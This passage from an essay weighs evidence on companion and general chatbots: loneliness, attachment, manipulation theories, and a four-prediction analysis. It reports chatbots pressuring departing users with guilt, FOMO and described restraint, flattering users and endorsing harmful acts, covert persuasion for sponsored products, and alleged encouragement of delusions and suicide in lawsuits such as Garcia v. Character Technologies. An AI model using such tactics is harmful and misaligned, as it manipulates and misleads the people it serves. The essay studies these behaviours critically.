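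Diyi Yang, who led the research, concluded in comments published by Stanford (2026) that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey cannot support that conclusion. Participants answered it only once, and those with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so some of them were probably unhappy before they started. An early version of the paper also reported that companionship use was associated with especially low well-being among people who lacked human support. The revised paper, which has the same title as the one in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found no evidence that companionship use changed the link between a small social network and low well-being. This result does not support the hope that companions make up for missing friends, or the claim that they hurt isolated people more than others.

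Following people over time helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a twelve-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so may in turn have made them lonelier. Muldoon and Parke's theory predicts such a cycle. But a bereavement during the year could also cause both chatbot use and later loneliness, and a study without random assignment cannot fully rule that out.

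*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They were assigned to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with conversations on topics people chose themselves, but they also tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. The voices at first seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

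The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result, like a survey's, can't show that heavier use caused these differences. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, concludes more cautiously that outcomes depend on how people use a chatbot and how vulnerable they are. The trial therefore gives some support to those who regard the comfort as harmless but worry about how it is used, and no clear support to those who think the comfort itself does damage.

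A recent experiment poses a problem for both views. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 625 active ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed (−0.16, p = 0.02). But 84.4% of participants said they used AI mostly to get things done, and some had asked other people for help when they could not ask ChatGPT.

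The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can add to loneliness without offering affection, by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked a colleague. If so, making chatbots less affectionate would solve only part of the problem.

### Attachment and addiction

Psychologists define attachment more narrowly than fondness. In the classic theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort when distressed, feels safe enough to explore because of them, and suffers when they part. Addiction also has strict criteria, which require a person to lose control of a habit, let it crowd out other parts of life, or carry on despite real harm.

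In a review that Dolan described on 2 December 2026, Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University applied these standards to the research. They examined 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025, ten of them peer-reviewed, and distinguished between physical robots, scripted chatbots and apps based on language models. People in these studies formed bonds that meant a lot to them, but the reviewers judged that none of this evidence showed true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

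This review is the best support for the view that talk of attachment and addiction goes beyond the evidence, but it is modest. The records of the original database search had not survived, so the team rechecked each included study, dropped two and added one it had missed. The team does not claim the review is complete. The twelve studies also cover such different machines that they may not settle the question. The review gives people a reason to stop calling chatbot users addicts, but it cannot rule out that some are addicted.

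An experiment summarised by De Freitas points the same way. Its 183 participants were assigned to spend 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This counts against the view that companions are addictive by nature, though people who take up a chatbot because an experimenter asked them to may be quite unlike those who seek out a partner.

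Researchers who do believe in chatbot addiction start from people who say they have it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes addiction to role play, to a companion, and to an endless series of questions and answers. According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the researchers analysed 334 Reddit posts by users who called themselves addicted or feared that they were, and compared the posts with six components of addiction, such as conflict and relapse. The posts are not diagnoses, but they are good evidence that some people struggle to stop. They cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected only posts by users who reported or feared addiction.

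Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes a definition of addiction as excessive attachment with difficulty stopping, and a study that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* uses "dependence" only for cases in which people have lost control or their lives have suffered. The widower might count as dependent on the looser definitions because he would miss his evening conversation, but on the stricter one he would count only if he had tried and failed to cut down, or had stopped answering his daughter's calls.

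When Replika removed erotic role play, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal, while accepting that clinicians could not diagnose it as such. But people also feel grief and anger when a friend dies, and that is not usually called withdrawal. Using the word here suggests that users were better off without what they lost, when they may have lost something of value.

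One way to tell attachment from habit is to ask whether a substitute would do. Someone grieving for their husband would not accept another person just because he had the same manners. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, the users' impressions of it had begun to converge with those of their own companions. This suggests that at least some of what people see in a companion transfers quickly to another chatbot, which would count against attachment in the classic sense. But people who see two chatbots similarly may still be unwilling to swap one for the other, and many Replika users plainly were unwilling.

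Other findings make attachment look more likely. *Human-AI attachment* argues that some apps, including Replika, evoke the kind of behaviour people show towards human attachment figures. Harvard's D3 Institute describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked it below the people they knew. But closeness is only one part of the classic definition of attachment. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests studying whether people who cannot adapt to losing a particular companion suffer for longer than their general dependence on AI would predict. Until someone does that study, the sceptics are right to ask for more careful language.

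Users can be harmed whether or not a clinician would call them addicts. For example, a man who spends two hours a night on something he no longer enjoys has lost that time.

### Three accounts of manipulation

A company could also wrong its users by the way it produces a feeling, even if the feeling does no damage. That wrong is usually called manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Two cases bring out the differences. In one, the widower writes on the anniversary of his wife's death, the chatbot replies with sympathy, he says goodnight and it says goodnight. In the other, a woman tells a chatbot that she has to go, and it replies, "Running off again? Typical." She stays for another ten minutes to argue. (What keeps people talking after a farewell is a matter for the next section.)

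Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence that undermines someone's ability to decide for themselves, usually by exploiting a weakness. It differs from persuasion, which offers people reasons openly, and from coercion, which removes their acceptable choices with their knowledge.

On this account, there seems to be nothing wrong with the chatbot comforting the widower, since he asked for sympathy and got it. The case would be less clear if the company had selected the chatbot's warmth because warm replies bring lonely people back, since he couldn't see that influence. The insult poses the opposite difficulty because it is, in one sense, not hidden. The woman sees it and knows that it annoyed her, though she may not know that training favoured such remarks because people answer them. On this account, the insult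 is wrong only if a hidden purpose counts as a hidden influence, which is a natural extension to systems that learn from their users. But the company would then seem blameless as soon as it published its methods, even if the woman went on arguing every night.

Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of what the manipulator thinks would be right for that person. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous of a faithful wife. On this account, manipulation need not be secret. A mother who openly makes her adult son feel guilty for taking a holiday is manipulating him if she knows he has nothing to feel guilty about.

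Whether the widower's comfort is faulty depends on what he feels. It is good for him to feel calmer on a sad day, but he would be mistaken to feel that the chatbot loves him, and a company that set out to produce that feeling, knowing it was false, would be manipulating him. This is the most useful part of the objection that nobody really cares about the user. It applies to companies that advertise a companion "who cares", as Replika's maker has done, but not to a chatbot that only helps someone through a bad evening.

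The woman's anger is probably faulty too, because nobody has insulted her and an argument with a program is hardly worth ten minutes. But she might reasonably be angry with the company, and then her anger would not be faulty even though it kept her there. Noggle's account also requires an intention, and if the remark emerged from training without anyone at the company knowing, no one tried to make her angry.

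Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) deals better with that possibility. Klenk argues that manipulation is always careless, though only sometimes hidden. On his account, trying to get someone to do something is manipulation if the method isn't chosen because it shows them a reason to do it. A salesman who mentions a car's mileage because the buyer ought to know it is persuading her. If he would as happily have mentioned his sick child if that would sell the car, he is manipulating her, even if both statements are true.

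The insult is most clearly manipulative on Klenk's account. The remark shows the woman no reason to stay, and a company that keeps it because it works does not care whether she has one. The remark counts as manipulation even though she noticed it, her anger was fair, and she felt worse. On this account, then, a chatbot can manipulate people without making them feel good.

Under the same account, if the company selected sympathetic replies only because they raise retention, it was careless about the widower's reasons, and the chatbot's goodnight was manipulative even though it did him good. Most people would not expect so harsh a verdict, and some will take it as proof that the account is too broad. A café that plays pleasant music to make customers linger is no more interested in their reasons, yet few would accuse it of manipulation. One can answer that the café does manipulate its customers,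 but that this hardly matters because its influence is slight and their decision trivial. That answer is fair, but it means that showing a chatbot to be manipulative is not enough to show a serious wrong.

On Klenk's account, a critic would look at what the company rewarded before looking at how the user felt. Chai's system chose the draft most likely to get an answer, and its score did not measure whether the user had a good reason to answer. Slingshot's balanced mix gave some weight to signs that the user was making progress, so its choice of replies depended at least partly on something the user had reason to want.

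## The manipulation harms the concept predicts, and the evidence for each

Deriving harms to users from the concept of affective labour requires the added premise that a firm decides which feelings the chatbot produces and that the firm's income depends on continued contact with the user. This premise would not hold for a charity that gave the same chatbot away.

For an app that earns money by the minute, as one that carries advertising roughly does, the monthly income from a user is

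$$\text{income} = n \times t \times p$$

where $n$ is the number of visits, $t$ their average length and $p$ what each minute earns. At the $0.03 an hour that Ark Invest estimated for companion apps, someone who visits 20 times a month for 15 minutes brings in 15 cents. The company can earn more by making visits longer, by getting the user to return more often or by making each minute worth more. It also gains if the user has fewer people to see, since that leaves more time for the app. Feelings can help with all of this, which gives four predictions:

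- Chatbots will put pressure on people who try to leave, because the end of a visit is the easiest point at which to lengthen it. The prediction would fail if apps that depend on contact let people go as readily as apps that don't, or if the pressure kept nobody.
- The deference of service work will turn into flattery, because people return to those who agree with them. Evidence against this would be chatbots that endorse users no more than human advisers do, users who prefer to be corrected, or flattery that leaves people's judgement intact.
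- Companies will use the bond to sell things and to obtain personal information. This would be wrong if people bought no more from a chatbot they were fond of than from one they had just met, and confided no more in it.
- Users' ties with other people will weaken, or they will come to expect a chatbot's patience from their friends. A trial that assigned companions at random and found friendships unchanged would count against this.

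A company that charges a flat subscription has just as much reason to flatter users, but less reason to annoy those who want to log off for the night. The predicted harms can occur without anyone intending them, because training that rewards engagement can favour manipulative behaviour without anyone noticing.

### Pressure at the moment of leaving

People often say goodbye to a chatbot even though they could just close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions. They found farewells in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. In long conversations the share could exceed half. An app can therefore use a goodbye to detect that a user is about to leave, and the users who say goodbye tend to be the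 ones who talk most.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss, which the researchers call FOMO (fear of missing out)
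- implying that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes
- pressing the user with questions
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as a grab of the arm

The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a well-being app. The overall figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 farewells) excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31.2%. A language model wrote the user's side of the conversations, although the abstract calls them "real farewells", so the audit measures how the apps respond when a new user says goodbye after a few messages.

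Flourish is the closest thing to a test of the premise about income. It is a public benefit corporation, and at the time it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. But it is a single app, and it differs from the others as much in purpose as in income.

The differences among the other five fit the premise less well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, so they had the most to gain from extra minutes of use. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates, but Chai had the lowest of the five, even though it had openly trained its chatbots to get replies. The choice of characters may explain some of this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters shown on the screen, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when a user leaves.

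De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 people. Each person talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. The experiment did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the results with the audit.

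| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing with questions | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
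| The chatbot will suffer | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got the neutral farewell. The paper's "up to 14×" appears to come from dividing the increase of 3.37 messages by the neutral figure of 0.23 and rounding down.

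Both multiples make the effect sound bigger than it was, because hardly anyone wrote back after the neutral farewell. The best tactic gained about three messages and 82 seconds, worth less than a tenth of a cent at $0.03 an hour. Some of the gap also comes from the wording, since a person has to answer to find out what the "one more thing" is, while a wish for a peaceful day needs no reply. The participants were also leaving because the experimenters had told them to, so they had less reason to go than someone who needed to do something else.

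Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after one of the tactics, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. A company's own measures would count these repeated goodbyes as engagement, and therefore as a success.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Participants also rated how they felt just after Jessie's reply. When Jessie hinted at one more thing, curiosity helped explain the extra messages, words and time. Under all five tactics, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which is consistent with people staying just long enough to tell the chatbot off. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase.

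Analyses of this kind are weaker than the experiment, because nobody assigned people to be curious or angry. Curiosity and enjoyment were also correlated across people (0.74), which makes them hard to separate. A follow-up with 1,160 people gives firmer evidence. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57. The hint also worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it didn't depend on much of a bond.

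Some people also kept talking out of politeness. Of the 250 conversations, 42.8% contained a polite or softened reply, rising to over half when Jessie had said that the user was leaving too soon or that she needed them. One participant reassured her, "You have been more than enough." These people were courteous to a program whose messages pressed them to stay, whereas airline passengers have no duty to return an attendant's courtesy.

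The people who kept talking because of the hint were enjoying themselves no more than those who got a neutral goodbye, so enjoyment is not what keeps people from leaving at that point. This counts against the view that companion chatbots hold their users mainly by being pleasant. It is less of a problem for the concept of affective labour, because Hardt and Negri's definition covers any affect, including curiosity and anger. Hochschild's bill collectors were also paid to produce unpleasant feelings.

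Good feeling may still explain why someone opens the app every evening, or why they forgive it for being clingy. The experiment can't show this, because its participants had never talked to Jessie before and the researchers paid them to do so. Guilt may also take more than 15 minutes to develop. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial is a better guide to longer relationships. In that trial, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment of the warm chatbots faded.

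### What the tactics cost the company

Forceful tactics can drive customers away. People who read the exchange in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm rated their intention to warn others about the app at 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 35 for those who read the neutral farewell. They were also more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued (37 compared with 17). Participants in the earlier experiment complained on Reddit without being asked, and one wrote that Jessie's reply reminded them of former friends and "gave me the ICK".

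Readers rated the hint about one more thing as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but they were no more likely to say they would leave the app, complain about it or want the company sued. They were reacting to a few lines about an imaginary product, and someone who got the same hint every night might tire of it. Still, if companies responded only to complaints and cancellations, they would drop the threats and pleas but retain the hint, which holds people longest.

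The audit suggests that most companies had not done this. The most effective tactic made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies. Claims that the chatbot would suffer were more common, although they drew the fewest messages from users and lost nearly as much goodwill as physical restraint. A company that had carefully tuned its farewells would have chosen differently. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the messages come from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. The prediction is right about what the apps do, but it is less certain that income from longer visits is the reason.

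### Deference that turns into flattery

When Delta's trainer said that a passenger is "never wrong", little more than a drink or a seat was at stake. People ask chatbots about quarrels, money and symptoms, and a chatbot that treats them as never wrong on these subjects will give them bad advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. For each model and each type of text, they calculated

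$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that approve}}{\text{replies that approve} + \text{replies that don't}}$$

and left out replies that took no explicit position.

On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than human advisers did. They endorsed the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases. The human rate for those posts was zero because the researchers had selected posts on which readers condemned the writer. When the models took a clear position on statements about harmful acts, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly one in ten, which is still a lot for acts such as forgery.

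Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such approval affects them. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their conduct or didn't. On seven-point scales, the endorsed group felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments that used imagined conflicts.

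Participants rated the flattering replies higher, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", although it had only their side of the story and its replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things. These results are close to what the prediction requires, but they show only that participants intended to return.

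Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and left out a neutral reply because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore can't show how far flattery moved people from where they started. Criticism may have produced much of the difference by making people more willing to apologise. A person who feels in the right may also be right, and apologising is sometimes a mistake. But people usually ask for advice to hear something they had not thought of, and flattery deprives them of that even if it doesn't change their opinion.

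One of the experiments separated flattery from warmth and found that the flattery caused the harm. Half the replies had a friendly, human-like tone and half a neutral one, and the tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, people who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but flattery affected both groups' judgements about equally. Removing affectionate phrases from a chatbot and labelling its replies as AI would therefore not remove this harm.

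However, training a model to be warm can make it agree more with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five language models on these replies, then asked the original and warm models the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

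The warm versions made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, which is below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the rise was 11.9 points. The warm versions also agreed more often with users who stated a false belief.

To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. These models were about as accurate as the originals or more so. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one of the smaller models. Since they could still answer such questions, their lower accuracy seems to come from how they trade off accuracy against agreeableness in open conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from human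 writing, in which kind people often avoid contradicting anyone.

This matters for service chatbots because a business that asks for warmth may not realise that it could also make the chatbot more likely to agree with users. However, businesses usually script empathy through written instructions. When the researchers used instructions instead of retraining, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently. Companies that build companion chatbots are more likely to retrain a model, and their users are more likely to say they are sad.

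Both papers tested models from GPT-4o's era, so newer models may do better. Ibrahim and colleagues also added emotions and false beliefs to quiz questions, a combination that may be rare in practice. But the two papers support each other. Cheng and colleagues found that people's judgement is distorted by a chatbot's agreement, not by a warm tone alone, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warm can produce that agreement.

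The evidence is weaker on whether income from contact causes the flattery. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight, meaning people can download and run them without paying the developer a subscription, yet both these and the other models flattered users. Raters who like agreement can teach a model to flatter whether or not its developer sells subscriptions. But a company whose income depends on contact has a reason to leave the flattery in.

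### Selling through the bond

People trust a friend's recommendation more than a salesman's partly because the friend has nothing to gain. Advertising in a companion chatbot's conversations could exploit that trust. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues that the law should clearly separate commercial from non-commercial conversations and prohibit undisclosed promotion in affectionate exchanges. The argument draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that each social setting has its own norms about what information may flow and why. For example, a patient tells a doctor things that she would not want the doctor to pass to a shop.

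Figueroa accepts that the loss to any one user will usually look trivial and is more concerned about what advertising would do to conversation in general. But one man lost $10,000 to in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. A ban on hidden advertisements for other products would not have helped him or the woman who paid her companion app to end a quarrel. In both cases the companion was itself the product, which makes affection hard to separate from selling.

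General assistants, which people also use for company, now carry large-scale advertising. OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. By late October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts annualized advertising revenue at $1 billion by the end of August, when more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week. That is at most about a dollar a year per weekly user, so OpenAI has plenty of reason to try to earn more from each conversation.

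*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's ad system uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of conversation before it runs an auction and places an advertisement. What someone has told the chatbot can therefore affect which advertisements they see, even if no advertiser reads the conversation.

OpenAI says that advertisements are labelled and do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company checks each conversation to help keep advertisements out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. This precaution is sensible, and it implies that such contexts occur. But the check relies on the text of the conversation, and a person who asks for a diet plan may not mention how miserable she is. One advertiser is WeightWatchers, whose cost for each customer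 gained through ChatGPT was 15.3% below its benchmark for paid search, according to a measurement firm.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much a chatbot can sell when its answers do serve the advertiser. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book, which they could keep or exchange for a dollar. A random fifth of the catalogue had secretly been marked as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. People who saw no bias scored zero for accuracy in the table's last column.

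| How the sponsored books appeared | People who chose one | Average accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

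Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference on its own. The large effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and labels did not significantly reduce it. ChatGPT's advertisements, as OpenAI describes them, are closest to the second row, because they are labelled and separate from the answer. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that these advertisements steer people strongly, but good reason to worry about companies letting advertisers influence the answers.

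The harm in the experiment was small. People the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep their book as anyone else. When they learned what had happened, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points, compared with 1.2 points among those who had used search. The book was worth only about a dollar, so people might feel worse about a loan or a course of treatment.

Most importantly for the prediction, these people had no bond with the chatbot. They used a shopping assistant once, and it nearly tripled sales of sponsored books, so a chatbot can sell without the customer's affection. Salvi and colleagues did not test whether it would sell more if the customer were fond of it. An experiment could test this by having a companion chatbot recommend a book to people who had used it for a month, and having an unfamiliar chatbot recommend the same book to others.

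### Confidences

People confided in chatbots long before companies sold advertising around them. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that asked open-ended questions. Figueroa recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program but still asked him to leave the room while she used it.

Evidence is mixed on whether a bond with a chatbot leads people to reveal more personal information. De Freitas and colleagues cite work by Carolin Ischen and others as evidence that people disclose more data to human-like chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes another experiment, in which 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. Over time, they liked it less and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was much cruder than today's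 companion chatbots, so this may only show that people stop confiding in a dull chatbot.

These findings do not show any company using affection to get users to disclose personal information. Companion apps hardly need a special tactic for this, since users routinely tell them about their lives. The more practical concern is what a company later does with the information. OpenAI's advertising system for ChatGPT shows that conversations already have commercial uses.

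### Ties with other people

A 21-day trial found that word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion, though it mainly tested how such chatbots affect people's relationships. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They chose word games because these also involve typing alone on a screen. The analysis covers the 155 people who finished, and both groups did their task on more than six days a week.

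The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or people's reports of how the daily task had affected their relationships. The social health scale measures how people feel about their friends, their family and the quality of friendship in their lives. If Replika's patience had made human friends seem disappointing, these ratings should have fallen. People who were lonely, anxious or otherwise vulnerable at the start didn't report a greater impact than anyone else.

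One difference was that, after one and two weeks, people in the Replika group were more likely to say that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. They averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the word-game players, but the gap was no longer significant by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano treat this as a stronger desire to connect with others. That desire would be welcome if it led people to phone a friend, but it could also mean that Replika had left them wanting something it couldn't give.

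The researchers also found that people who saw Replika as more human-like reported a greater effect on their relationships, which they suggest may be cause for concern. Yet the effects these people reported were mostly positive, and their scores on the social health scale were no different. Replika may have helped them in ways the scale didn't capture, or people who like a chatbot may give it credit for more.

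A trial of this size has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but it would often miss a smaller one. The researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the relationship shallow. Among those who answered a follow-up, only 22% of the Replika group had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group, so the results apply more to people who try a companion than to those who become devoted to one.

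Other trials had similar results. Kirk and colleagues also found no clear effect of a chatbot's warmth on social health. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study in which researchers encouraged 89 people to discuss their feelings with a chatbot. These people became more attached to the chatbot, and they also reported liking time with other people more.

Some results point the other way. Participants in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial socialised slightly less by the end, though the change was tiny and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. People in Zhao and colleagues' experiment became less lonely without ChatGPT, but a bond with it is unlikely to explain this, since most had used it for practical tasks.

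The best evidence of damage to relationships comes from research on flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, a single conversation made people less willing to repair a real conflict with someone they knew. A user may see his sister as often as before but be less ready to apologise to her, whereas the usual fear is that a companion will take up the time that friends used to get. The effect occurred with a general assistant's style of advice and did not require affection.

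There is less evidence about what people expect of one another. Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment in which people watched a video of a robot either dancing like a person or moving objects like a machine. Those who saw the dancing robot were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers. If this holds for chatbots, simulated warmth could make things worse for the flight attendants and waiters who provide real warmth. A short video of a robot is weak evidence for that, but the idea is worth testing with customers who move between chatbots and human staff.

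### Verdicts on the four predictions

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at the moment of leaving | Manipulative replies to 37.4% of farewells on five apps and none on Flourish; all five tested tactics kept people longer | Supported, but curiosity, anger and politeness keep people talking rather than enjoyment, and nobody has shown that companies planned it |
| Deference turning into flattery | Eleven models endorsed users more than people did; flattery made people less willing to repair conflicts and more inclined to return; warmth training raised errors by 7.43 points | The best supported of the four, although approval ratings can produce flattery without any income from contact |
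| Using the bond to sell and to obtain confidences | A persuasive chatbot raised the choice of sponsored books from 22.4% to 61.2%; results on disclosure are mixed | Chatbots can sell very effectively without a bond; whether a bond adds to this is untested |
| Weaker ties with other people and changed expectations | No overall effect on social health in 21 days with Replika; flattering advice reduced willingness to make amends | Not supported for short-term companionship; supported for flattering advice about conflicts; little evidence on expectations |

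## Harms the concept misses, and rival explanations

The lawsuits against chatbot companies mostly allege poor replies to people in crisis, encouragement of self-harm, support for delusions, and sexual content that reached children. These alleged harms are worse than clinginess or flattery, and the concept of affective labour predicts few of them.

A man who writes that he can't go on needs a reply that recognises the danger and directs him to help. A chatbot that shows no warmth can fail to give that reply, as a search engine might, so affective labour doesn't explain the failure. The premise about income doesn't explain it either, since no company gains from a customer's death. Sexual content can harm a child whatever feeling it produces, and a better age check could keep it from children without changing how the chatbot treats adults.

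The concept comes closer to explaining harm from delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If that is true, flattery could explain why the chatbot agreed with him, but not why the agreement did so much damage. The damage would have depended on his illness and on the lack of safeguards that the suit also alleges.

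### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. She also sued the company's two founders, Google and Google's parent company. She alleged a defective product, wrongful death, and unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records on an app maker's website.

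Garcia's complaint alleged several kinds of wrong. According to a press release from the Office of Senator Padilla, who wrote California's law on companion chatbots, she claimed that the company lured her son in with addictive design and inappropriate subject matter, and that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he ended his life. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

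Character Technologies answered that the First Amendment ruled out all the mother's claims and that its app was not legally a product. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes its argument that liability would "violate the rights of millions of C.AI users" to take part in and receive protected speech. Google said it had no role in the death. In a public statement quoted by Middle Tennessee State University, Character Technologies said its goal was a space that was "engaging and safe".

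In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", and pointed to the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools.

The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. On 15 October, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice, so she cannot bring it again. The terms are not in the court record. Three other families' suits against the company also ended that month. Moen found that by 25 October no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

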